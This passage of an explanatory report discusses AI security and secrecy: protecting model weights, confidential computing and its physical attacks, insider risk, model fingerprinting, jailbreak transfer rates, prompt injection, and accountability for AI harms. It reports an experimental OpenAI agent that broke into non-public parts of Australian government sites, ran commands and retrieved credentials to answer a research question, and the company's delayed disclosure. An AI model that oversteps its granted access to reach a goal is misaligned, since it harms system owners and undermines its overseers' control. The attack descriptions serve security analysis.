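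Anthropic's protections of May 2025 included an early version of such limits. The limits cannot cover every copy, because a developer must sometimes send the weights to a backup or a cloud partner, and an intruder could try to use the same route. They also don't stop someone who can enter the building from carrying the weights out, since a drive smaller than a phone can hold 2 terabytes.

Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to be harder to compress, but this made the compressed copy only 3 to 10 per cent larger. They had more success with forensic watermarks, which are tiny changes to the weights that record when and where a copy was made. A developer that found a stolen copy of its model could read the watermark to learn which copy had leaked. The watermark survived some further training, but the researchers did not test it against deliberate removal. Watermarks don't prevent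 theft, and they are no help if the thief keeps the weights private.

### Confidential computing and remote attestation

A developer that sends its weights to a host has to trust the host's staff, who control the machines. Confidential computing is meant to reduce that trust. The processor sets aside a protected area, encrypts the memory that belongs to it, and refuses to let other software read it, including the host's own operating system. Remote attestation lets the developer check, from a distance, that such an area exists and which program is running in it. The two work together as follows:

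1. The chip's manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip at the factory and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the protected area starts, the chip computes a hash of the software in it. A hash is a short number that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the software.
3. The developer sends the chip a random number. The chip signs that number together with the hash and sends both back. The random number prevents the host from replaying an old answer.
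4. The developer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches a program it has approved.
5. The developer then sends the key that decrypts the weights, locked so that only this protected area can open it.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts answering requests.

The host can store and copy the encrypted files, but it never receives the key. If someone changes the program so that it writes the weights to disk, the hash changes and the developer withholds the key. A customer could use the same method to check which model is answering, if the signed statement also includes a hash of the weights.

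Attestation identifies a program without showing that it is safe. If the approved software has a flaw that lets an intruder read the weights, the hash will still match. An observer may also be able to infer secrets from the timing or pattern of memory use, which encryption doesn't fully hide. A large model runs on many accelerators, so all of them and the connections between them need protection. The scheme also depends on the manufacturer keeping its signing keys secret, because anyone who obtained them could vouch for a fake chip.

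Physical access is a more serious problem, since the host owns the building. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that recovers secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors by connecting a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory. The recovered keys included those used to sign attestations, so an attacker could forge the attestation the developer relies on. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their protections. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious administrator or a remote hacker, but less well against a determined host or a government that can seize the machines.

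Nevo and colleagues still list it among their urgent recommendations. They consider it harder to implement than the others but report strong agreement in industry that it is worth doing. For the longer term, they suggest specialized hardware that would store the weights and process requests without ever releasing the weights, much as banks already keep cryptographic keys in sealed devices.

### Insiders

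Developers need people to write the approved program, hold the keys and repair the machines, even if they monitor these people and divide powers among them.

In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and prosecutors charged him with planting an audio recorder at the company. Officials allege that he wanted to capture sensitive conversations about its technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Staff had found the device around 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room. The complaint also describes a similar recorder in his bag, according to Kanchwala's *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (2026). A court filing alleges that he used a staff AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia,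 and Reuters reported that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. He has not been convicted.

Mint's *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports that OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The allegations concern an attempt to overhear executives, so even if true, they are weak evidence about how well OpenAI guards its weights. They would show that someone with a staff badge could get into a room without permission and leave a device there for about two days before anyone found it.

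Former employees were not surprised, Reuters reported. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in one large repository. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search one that large. In July 2026, researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including the repository.

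OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store does not contain the weights. It said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Two people told Reuters that the company had begun to change its approach, and one said a senior executive had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

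These accounts are compatible. An intruder who reads the shared code would not get the weights, but might learn how the company's systems fit together and which to try next. The five people mainly described access to code and research documents, and both OpenAI and one of the five said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI said the weights are not in the shared code, but it did not tell Reuters how many people can access the places where they are kept.

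Stricter controls would slow down the researchers who use the weights every day. If every experiment on the weights needed a second person's approval, a thief would need an accomplice, but a researcher who runs 20 experiments a day would need 20 approvals. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. OpenAI disputes that it neglects security.

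## Whether hiding these facts improves security

Developers restrict access to their weights because a thief could use them. Some security specialists give a similar reason for hiding a model's name, network address or building, which is that attackers can do less harm if they know less. The argument makes three claims:

1. Attackers need the fact, or attack much more effectively with it.
2. The fact stays hidden long enough to matter.
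3. Hiding it costs defenders less than it costs attackers.

The claim about cost needs care. A company that spends $10,000 to cost a state $1 million gains nothing if the state pays and succeeds anyway, so the better comparison is with the harm that secrecy prevents. Let q be the chance that the fact is still hidden when an attack comes, L₁ the expected damage if the attacker knows the fact, L₂ the expected damage if not, and C the cost of hiding it. Secrecy is then worthwhile if

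q(L₁ − L₂) > C.

If attackers don't need the fact, L₁ − L₂ is close to zero, and even a perfectly kept secret is worth very little.

### The case for secrecy

Security engineers usually practise defence in depth, which means combining several defences so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. Mello (2026), in *LLMmap puts its finger on ML attacks*, quotes David Lindner of Contrast Security, who considers a model's anonymity a vital part of this approach. Lindner argues that hiding a model's identity stops attackers from using automated tools to find and exploit known weaknesses across the internet.

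Hiding a building has a more obvious purpose, because a drone crew or a saboteur needs to know where it is. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the company Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) describe touring a data centre with former special forces operators and conclude that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion site out of action for at least six months. They recommend building the most sensitive sites far from cities, where they would be harder for adversaries to observe or infiltrate, and warn that municipal records and freedom-of-information requests could reveal important details. The public version of their report leaves out how the attack would work, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking the estimate.

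*Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the broadest case for secrecy. He wants laboratories to protect their weights and training methods with isolated data centres, vetted staff and secure offices. His best example is from 1940, when Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite could be used in a nuclear chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish them. A few months later Walther Bothe, in Germany, wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. He had no published figure to check his result against, and the German project pursued heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner considers this decisive. Some historians doubt it, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, suspected that impurities had spoiled Bothe's measurement.

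Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security might slow research by 10 per cent, but thinks America would do better to keep an edge at 90 per cent of full speed than to have everything stolen. The slowdown can be worthwhile even if only some advances are being stolen. If a laboratory now keeps half of its advances from rivals, a 10 per cent slowdown still leaves it with more secret advances if the extra security raises that share above 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 56 per cent. But *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security strong enough to resist states would slow both safety and capabilities research "a lot". If research slowed by half, the laboratory would have to keep every advance secret just to have as many secret advances as it does now.

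Other critics object to presenting AI as a matter of national security at all. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that doing so makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely.

Aschenbrenner may be right, but he argues for guarding weights and methods, not for hiding a model's name or the site where it runs. The guards and disconnected networks he proposes would still work at a well-known address.

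### What an attacker gains from knowing the model

An attacker who knows which model a service runs can look up weaknesses that other people have found in it. The attacker can also practise on the model without sending anything to the service. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, point out that anyone can download a published model and study it in private, or test a proprietary one through its developer's API.

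Pasquini and colleagues say that attacks tailored to a known version succeed significantly more often, and they cite many studies in which tailored inputs did better than generic ones. A defender needs to compare attackers who know the model with attackers who don't, which differs somewhat because an attacker may know the model and still use a generic attack, or tailor an attack to one model and find that it works on another.

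A 2023 experiment gives some idea of how much less effective an attack is when the attacker prepares it on the wrong model. Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to develop text that made a model ignore its safeguards. The text worked almost every time on Vicuna, an open model. They then tried text developed on open models against closed ones, counting a success if any of several versions worked. It succeeded nearly 90 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5, about half the time on GPT-4, and about 2 per cent of the time on Claude 2.

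Preparing on the wrong model therefore barely reduced the attacker's success in one case and almost eliminated it in another. Some of the difference may reflect how well each model resisted attacks in general, and all of these models are now old. A better test would compare attacks on the same services with and without knowledge of the model. Without that comparison, the size of the advantage from knowing the model remains uncertain.

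Many attacks don't depend on the model's name. Noah Stone of the security company GreyNoise told Mello that prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text a model will read, has worked in many documented cases when the attacker didn't know which model was running. He thinks the name matters most when the target is an agent that can use tools, because an attacker who knows how the model tends to behave can more easily steer it into unauthorised actions.

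Attackers can usually find a hidden model's name with little effort. LLMmap asks eight questions and correctly names a model on its list more than 95 per cent of the time. Hiding the name therefore does little more than make attackers ask those questions, unless the model isn't on the list or the service notices the test. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) noted a lack of effective countermeasures and set out to develop some. Pasquini and colleagues doubt that a practical countermeasure exists, because the clues come from the model's ordinary behaviour.

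Lindner's concern about automated tools is the best argument for hiding the name. Suppose a newly discovered flaw affects one model version, which 200 of 10,000 services run. If all the services name their models, an attacker can go straight to those 200. If none do, the attacker has to ask each of the 10,000 services eight questions, which takes about 22 hours at one question a second. The delay could help if the operators know about the flaw and use the time to fix it.

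*Protecting Sensitive Information*, an article about terrorism, treats a fact as sensitive if terrorists might use it and would find it considerably harder, or impossible, to assemble on their own. By this standard, most models' names are not sensitive. An attacker needs a building's coordinates to strike it, but Epoch's researchers have found many large sites from public evidence. An operator's name is often much harder to discover, so hiding it protects scammers and dissidents more. Harris and Harris's redacted attack is a borderline case. Publishing it would help amateurs, but Harris and Harris were struck by how quickly people with military experience thought of it, so a hostile state could probably do the same.

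### Secrets that can be replaced

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) compares a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but others soon learn to walk around it. If the defender keeps filling in old pits and digging new ones, that knowledge becomes useless and each attack is like the first.

The owner of a running model can change an endpoint's address or a credential in much the same way. Nobody can move a finished data centre, and nobody can recall a published copy of a model's weights. A model's developer can't be replaced either, though a company that loses its anonymity loses much less than one that loses its weights. Past cases show both how quickly outsiders learned some of these secrets and what the owners could do afterwards:

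| Secret | How long it held | What the owner could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Address of Claude Mythos Preview | No later than the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's source | Change the address and tighten access |
| Hugging Face credentials stolen in July 2026 | Unclear | Replace them |
| Developer of Pony Alpha | Two days until a test pointed to Z.ai | Confirm it or stay silent |
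| LLaMA's weights | About a week after Meta offered them to researchers | Ask websites to remove copies |
| Location of Stargate UAE | About five months from the start of construction | Add defences or build elsewhere |

The replaceable secrets in the table didn't last longer than the others, but their owner can end the exposure by replacing them. The table leaves out secrets that nobody has uncovered, so it can't show how long a typical secret lasts.

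How often the owner replaces a secret makes a large difference. Suppose outsiders take D days on average to discover an address, with the same chance of success each day, and the owner changes it every T days. The share of the time for which outsiders know the current address is

1 − (D/T)(1 − e^(−T/D)).

If D is 30 days, an outsider knows the address about 11 per cent of the time when the owner changes it weekly, and about 92 per cent of the time when the owner changes it yearly. This assumes that the old address gives no clue to the new one. If the owner builds every address from the same pattern, an outsider who has learned the pattern may need only minutes to find the next one.

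The owner also needs to make these changes on a schedule, because there may be no sign that a secret has leaked. In a mailing-list reply to Swire, the security specialist Dave Aitel (2004) argued that people notice when somebody steals a chair but may not know that somebody has broken into their computer.

Secrets that can't be replaced may still be worth keeping if they matter only for a short time. The wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" was partly about sailing times, which were useless to the enemy once a ship reached port. Fermi's result had to stay secret for only a few years. Stolen weights also lose some of their value as better models appear, but a data centre can remain a target for decades.

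### What secrecy costs the defenders

Anonymity can expose a service's users to impersonators, as it did with Ox Alpha. Customers also can't check an unnamed supplier's security record or look up known flaws in its model. If a customer operates another service, that service's users are exposed to the same problem. Carl Vincent of the security company Straiker told Mello that most companies that build on AI models don't know those models well.

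People who find flaws also need someone to report them to. A researcher who discovers a dangerous weakness in an unnamed model can report it to the relay, but has to trust the relay to pass it on. If the researcher publishes a warning instead, the model's users may not realise it applies to them. ISACA's *Exposing the Fallacies of Security by Obscurity* argues that telling both the vendor and the public about a flaw lets the vendor fix it and lets others contribute solutions and judge how urgently to act. Users who aren't told may miss the fix, as many Ollama operators did.

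Publicity also helps attackers, and AI has strengthened this objection. PentesterLab (2026), a security-training company, says that AI has made it much easier to turn small pieces of public information into working attacks. The time it takes others to reconstruct a flaw after its developer releases a fix is shrinking quickly. Developers can reduce the danger by preparing the fix before announcing the flaw, but owners who are slow to update will still be exposed.

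Secrecy can also weaken the pressure to fix security flaws. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws that together would have let somebody reach and copy some of the company's most valuable secrets. He said staff had reported them, but nobody had fixed them for months. This is one person's account, and outsiders could not confirm it at the time, which is part of the problem with secrecy. A military also gets less use out of a system when few people know about it. Airforce Technology adds that military planners tend to undervalue the drawbacks of secrecy because the lost opportunities never become tangible.

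### Swire's model

Swire, a law professor and former privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, developed his comparison of pits and computers into a fuller model in 2004. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, contrasts the sailors' slogan with one from computer security, "no security through obscurity". Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* explains how he reconciles them, by asking separately how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders:

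| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell those who can use it |
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: secrecy achieves little | Open source: publish it |

A model's name usually belongs in the open-source group, because attackers can find it easily and customers can use it to check for known flaws. The exact location of a data centre's power equipment belongs in the military group, at least until clear pictures of it are public. An unfixed flaw in a popular model belongs in the information-sharing group, because operators need to know about it but attackers could use it too. The location of weights that anyone can download belongs in the public-domain group.

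The security blog Shostack + Friends (2004) responded to Swire by dividing information into public, restricted and underground markets. A flaw may be unknown to the public but already on sale to criminals. Disclosing it then helps attackers less than the system's owner supposes, and still helps defenders.

Swire expects secrecy to work best when an attack is the first of its kind, the attacker learns little from it, and attackers don't share what they learn. By these standards, secrecy protects a chatbot's name poorly, because anyone can question the chatbot repeatedly and post the answer online. It may not protect a building's location much better. Missile strikes are rare and expensive, but observers can look for the building as often as they like without attacking it, and one published satellite picture can show everyone where it is.

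Surveillance is different, because using a model doesn't reveal what its operator is watching for. An operator could publish its model's name and still keep secret which patterns of questions trigger an alarm. Attackers may eventually work out some of the rules, but they can't tell from a blocked account exactly which question triggered the block.

### Kerckhoffs's principle applied

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key needs to stay secret. A good key, such as an API credential, is hard to guess, known to few people and easy to replace. A random endpoint address is hard to guess, but every customer has to know it. A model's name and a data centre's location are poor keys because outsiders can work them out and the owner can't easily change them.

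Like a cipher's key, the weights are hard to guess and few people should have them. But replacing them means training another model, and a stolen copy keeps working, so they are more like the message that the cipher protects. Kerckhoffs's principle is not a reason to publish them, just as it is not a reason for an army to publish its messages.

Defenders of secrecy fairly reply that the principle only forbids relying on a hidden design, so a company may still hide one as an extra precaution. Byrden (2004) pointed out in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, a response to Swire, that supporters of disclosure don't ask for everything to be disclosed either. An operator is relying on a secret if it would have to shut down the service or rush to add a login when the secret became public. By this test, a company could safely withhold the address of a restricted model such as Mythos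 if the server also checked every account's permissions.

Hiding a model's address can weaken the main defence, the access check, if staff maintain the check less carefully because they think nobody will find the address. Suppose the check wrongly admits 1 per cent of the attackers who reach it, and hiding the address keeps 80 per cent of attackers away. If the two are independent, only 0.2 per cent of attackers get in. But if carelessness raises the check's failure rate to 6 per cent, 1.2 per cent get in, compared with 1 per cent if the company had published the address and maintained the check. In this example, hiding the address helps only if the failure rate stays below 5 per cent.

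### Two identical services

Two hypothetical chat services run the same model on similar machines with the same safeguards, but only one names the model. The model has a weakness that its developer hasn't fixed, and both services block an account after 20 suspicious requests.

A casual attacker has copied five prompts for each of ten models from a website, and one of the five for the model the service runs will work. If the service names its model, the attacker tries those five and succeeds. If the service hides the name, the attacker gets through the prompts for only four of the ten models before the account is blocked, so the chance of success is 40 per cent. Hiding the name therefore stops 60 per cent of such attackers, but only because the service also blocks accounts. Otherwise, the attacker would try all 50 prompts.

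A slightly better-informed attacker runs LLMmap first. Its eight questions and the five prompts make 13 requests, which is within the limit even if the service treats them all as suspicious. If LLMmap covers the model, the attacker will succeed about 95 per cent of the time, so the service gains almost nothing by not naming its model.

A state can learn a hidden model's name by spreading its questions over thousands of accounts, recruiting an employee, or breaking into a supplier that already knows it. The state probably wants the customers' conversations or the weights, and to get them it must defeat the same logins, monitoring and staff controls whether or not the service hides the name. Hiding the name may delay it by an afternoon. Hiding the building could matter more if the state planned a missile strike, but only until its analysts found the site.

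The unnamed service may even be the easier target. The state can set up a convincing imitation of it, because customers don't know whose name to look for. If a researcher publishes a warning about the model, those customers also won't know that it concerns them, so they can't ask whether the operator has dealt with the problem.

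## What secrecy does to accountability

Someone harmed by a model needs to find a person or organisation that must answer for what the model did. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a regulator. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a company that publishes a frank report about its model is open, but it is accountable only if somebody can question it about the report and act on the answers.

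The argument that secrecy damages accountability has two premises:

1. To judge harm done by a model, a forum needs to know which model acted, for whom and where.
2. The people who hold these facts have reasons to withhold them.

If both are true, secrecy shields the people responsible from judgement.

A court or other forum doesn't always need technical details about an AI system to hold its operator accountable. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom the chatbot on its website had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It didn't need to know what software had written the answer or where the computers were, because the chatbot was on the airline's own website.

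A forum nearly always needs the operator's name, since the operator is the one who can explain why the model was running. The other facts matter for particular questions. A regulator checking whether other services share a dangerous flaw needs the model's identity, and a town asking who will use its water needs to know which building the model will run in and who owns that building.

### The Medicare portal breach

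On 18 June 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the agent was trying to answer a research question. In training and evaluation, OpenAI gives its models questions like those users ask and expects them to answer from published statistics. It had asked this agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

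When the model had trouble finding the information, it discovered a way into the non-public part of the site, ran commands, and read internal files and source code while still looking for the answer. OpenAI said it had not authorised any of this. The model was experimental, never meant for release, and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. Australian officials said the site holds only aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

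OpenAI discovered the breach in August, when it reviewed old training runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released at a senator's request. In Australian dates, the delay divides as follows:

| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
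| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody, until OpenAI's review found it |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, from 11 September, staff at Services Australia, which runs the site |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | Also the Prime Minister's office and national cyber-security officials |

The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September. Only OpenAI knew the facts for at least 29 days, but it was responsible for only part of the delay. It sent its notice to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. Services Australia then took until 15 September to confirm the flaw.

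OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the organisations affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Asked why OpenAI hadn't gone to ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He accepted that neither reason was good enough.

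Kwon's account may well be true, and it suggests that a company can withhold facts out of caution or habit as well as self-interest. But OpenAI also had an obvious interest in delay, and the committee could not tell from the delay alone which motive mattered more. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent its email.

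OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. Its security team wrote in the email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI gave a fuller account in its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and IT-Online's report of the apology lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in those 18 days, but in the meantime anyone at Services Australia who relied on the email might have seen no reason to replace the credentials.

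OpenAI's review also found activity of varying seriousness at three other public bodies. At the Victorian health department, OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to query a reporting system. At a crime-statistics office in New South Wales, a model obtained settings and logs through a public mapping tool. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public already. OpenAI supplied most of the facts needed to tell a break-in from an ordinary download, so outsiders judging these cases have to start from its descriptions.

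Parliament can't easily check those descriptions. Information Age reports that OpenAI is using about 7,000 processors, at more than $500,000 a day, to search some 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, and has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A committee of 12 politicians could not repeat that search even if OpenAI handed over the records. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, a claim that is also unaudited.

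This case supports the premise about motives and opportunity more than the one about needing every fact. OpenAI described the model without naming it publicly, but the committee knew the operator, which was enough to start questioning the right company. To assess the danger of a repeat, an investigator would also want to know which model it was, whether OpenAI had used the same weights elsewhere, and whether any product is derived from it.

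The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the committee. The company also replaced live internet access in the affected research environments with stored copies of web pages and began monitoring training in real time. According to Kwon, these changes let it report a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours.

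Legal consequences have come more slowly. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, HeadTopics' compilation of other outlets' reports. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It plans to create a regulator that can punish companies and a duty to report such incidents. It may also make it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model. Parliament won't receive the legislation until 2027.

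The government has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason. That may be justified, because the review could describe weaknesses in other government systems. Withholding the review also means Australians have to accept the government's own summary of how well its agencies responded. The Defence Minister, Richard Marles, said the unpublished report makes clear that Australia already has very good cyber-security protections.

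### Undisclosed military use

OpenAI eventually disclosed the Medicare breach. Armed forces rarely volunteer information about the models they use, so the public tends to learn about them from insiders.

On 13 February 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces had used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the military had accessed Claude through Palantir, a data company whose software the Pentagon commonly uses, according to the text republished by To Vima (2026). The Defense Department declined to comment. Anthropic said it could not comment on whether anyone had used Claude in a particular operation, classified or otherwise. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

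According to Venezuela's defence ministry, the raid included bombing in Caracas and killed 83 people (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction*). Anthropic's usage policy prohibits customers from using Claude to facilitate violence, but the reports don't establish what Claude did. The *Journal* noted that such tools can do anything from summarising documents to controlling drones, and it would be unreasonable to judge a model that summarised weather reports the same way as one that chose targets.

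Here a forum would need more than the operator's name. Everyone knew who had carried out the raid, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the military had followed Anthropic's policy. Anthropic said that all uses must comply with the policy and that it works with partners to ensure this. Outsiders can't check that assurance, or tell whether the policy constrained the operation at all, while both the company and the military refuse to confirm that the model was used.

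The developer may not know much more than the public about how its model is used. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic contacted Palantir after the raid to raise concerns about how the military had used Claude. Anthropic denied raising such concerns with any partner outside routine technical discussions. If Axios was right, Anthropic had to ask an intermediary what its own model had been doing. Later that February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute over those limits predated the raid, but other developers could reasonably conclude that pressing a military customer is risky.

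Journalists learned much more about Israel's use of AI in Gaza because more insiders talked. For *‘Lavender’* (2024), in +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described Lavender, a program that rated people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. They said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects, and that the army's check of a sample found it wrong about 10 per cent of the time. For some targets, they said, they spent only about 20 seconds confirming the choice before a strike.

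If that error rate held for the whole list, it wrongly included about 3,700 people, though the army did not attack everyone on it. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to check independently that each target met the requirements of international law.

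The military's statement confirms that a system existed, but its role remains in dispute. The accounts of six officers with direct experience are good evidence of how their own units worked, particularly where their accounts agree. They are weaker evidence of practice across a whole army, and readers cannot question the officers because +972 had to protect their names. To settle the matter, an investigator would need records held by the army that show which strikes began with a Lavender rating, how long each check took, and what the officer looked at.

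There are serious reasons to keep some of this secret. A leak before an operation can warn the target and get soldiers killed. Afterwards, an enemy who knows which model analyses intercepted messages may be able to work out what kinds of false message it would classify as genuine. Details of the data that went into the model may also expose an informant or a tapped phone line.

The military's reasons for secrecy are strongest for an operation's inputs and methods, and weaker for the fact that it used a certain model. They also weaken over time, because armies replace their models and plans. None of them justifies keeping the records from a body with security clearance. A military that hides the records from everyone who could judge its conduct is avoiding accountability, whatever its reasons for hiding them from enemies.

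A later case shows that a host can know as little as the public about what a customer is doing. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud or AI products to harm people in Gaza, but noted that it couldn't see what customers did on their own machines. That August, +972, Local Call and *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud, partly in the Netherlands. Microsoft investigated again, now that the reporters had told it where to look. It checked business records, such as how much storage the unit was using, without reading the customer's files, and found evidence for parts of the report. In September it cut the unit off from some storage and AI services.

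### Data centres under other names

Secrecy about buildings usually begins before construction. A developer approaches a town through a company with an unfamiliar name and asks officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal what they learn. The officials may then discuss land, tax and water for months with a company that residents can't identify.

Local officials in the United States commonly sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) about data centres. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and his students requested records from Virginia's local governments and found that 25 of the 31 with existing or proposed data centres had signed NDAs. NBC News reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states in 2025 and found that officials had signed NDAs in most cases. Wisconsin Watch found at least four communities in its state that had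 signed them, including Beaver Dam, where the company turned out to be Meta.

Virginia has more data centres than any other state, so its 81 per cent may not hold elsewhere. Reporters also tend to look at projects that have already caused a dispute. The counts are good evidence that NDAs are routine in the industry, but they are too unrepresentative to give an exact national rate. They also don't distinguish between an NDA that protects only the design of a cooling system and one that hides the buyer's name, the number of buildings and the expected water use.

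Developers give several reasons for the agreements. A landowner who learns that the buyer is Amazon or Google may ask for far more money. Rivals could learn where a company plans to expand and buy the land or reserve the electricity first. Many proposals fail, and a company may not want to alarm a town over a project that might not go ahead. Some developers also cite security.

Land prices are a sound but temporary reason for secrecy. A company that has signed an option to buy at a fixed price no longer needs to hide its name from the seller. Once it has a contract with the utility, it also no longer needs to fear that rivals will reserve the electricity. Security is a weaker reason for hiding the owner or the water use, because Epoch's researchers routinely find large sites from permits and pictures, and knowing a site's monthly water use would be of little help to a saboteur. An NDA that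 lasts until after the council has voted therefore protects the developer from residents for longer than its commercial reasons require.

Residents of Tucson, Arizona, learned the intended user of a large data centre before the city council voted on it. Officials had discussed the project, called Project Blue, under NDAs, but in July 2025 the news site Arizona Luminaria found a county document that named Amazon's cloud division as the user. In August the council voted unanimously against annexing the site, a step that would have given it city water. Residents had objected to the water and electricity use before they knew Amazon was involved, so the discovery probably didn't decide the vote. The developer then revised its plans so that it could build outside the city limits.

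A bill introduced in Wisconsin in 2026 would stop local governments from signing NDAs about data centres, and Florida's Senate Bill 484, as introduced for that year's session, contained a similar ban for public agencies. If a ban covered only contracts, officials could still agree privately to keep quiet, and a shell company could still apply for a permit under its own name. Requiring applicants to name the ultimate owner and expected user before a council votes would deal with both problems, though a developer that has not yet found a tenant could truthfully leave the user blank.

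The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts to disclose information such as their energy use, except where the law protects it as a trade secret or as confidential. Sites used exclusively for defence or civil protection are exempt. The Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 set up a European database for the reports. The Commission and national governments must keep each site's figures confidential, and the public sees totals and averages for whole countries and for the Union.

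Aggregation protects companies from rivals, who might otherwise estimate their costs from their electricity use. It also removes the information that neighbours need most. Suppose a country has 100 data centres that together use 10 million cubic metres of water a year, and one of them uses 2 million in a dry valley. The published average is 100,000 cubic metres per site, a twentieth of what the site in the valley uses. A researcher comparing the efficiency of two companies' sites would also lack the figures for each site.

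Officials in this case have the facts, so the government can still hold sites accountable. But because the reports are kept from the public, nobody else can check whether the government has acted on them or notice that a site has reported an implausible figure.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Cases that reach the news are a biased sample, because reporters write about secrets that came out. A regular survey of what companies disclose gives a better idea of the trend. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100, with one point for each item they disclose about a leading model. The items cover what went into building the model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and what happens after release, such as who uses it and what harm it does.

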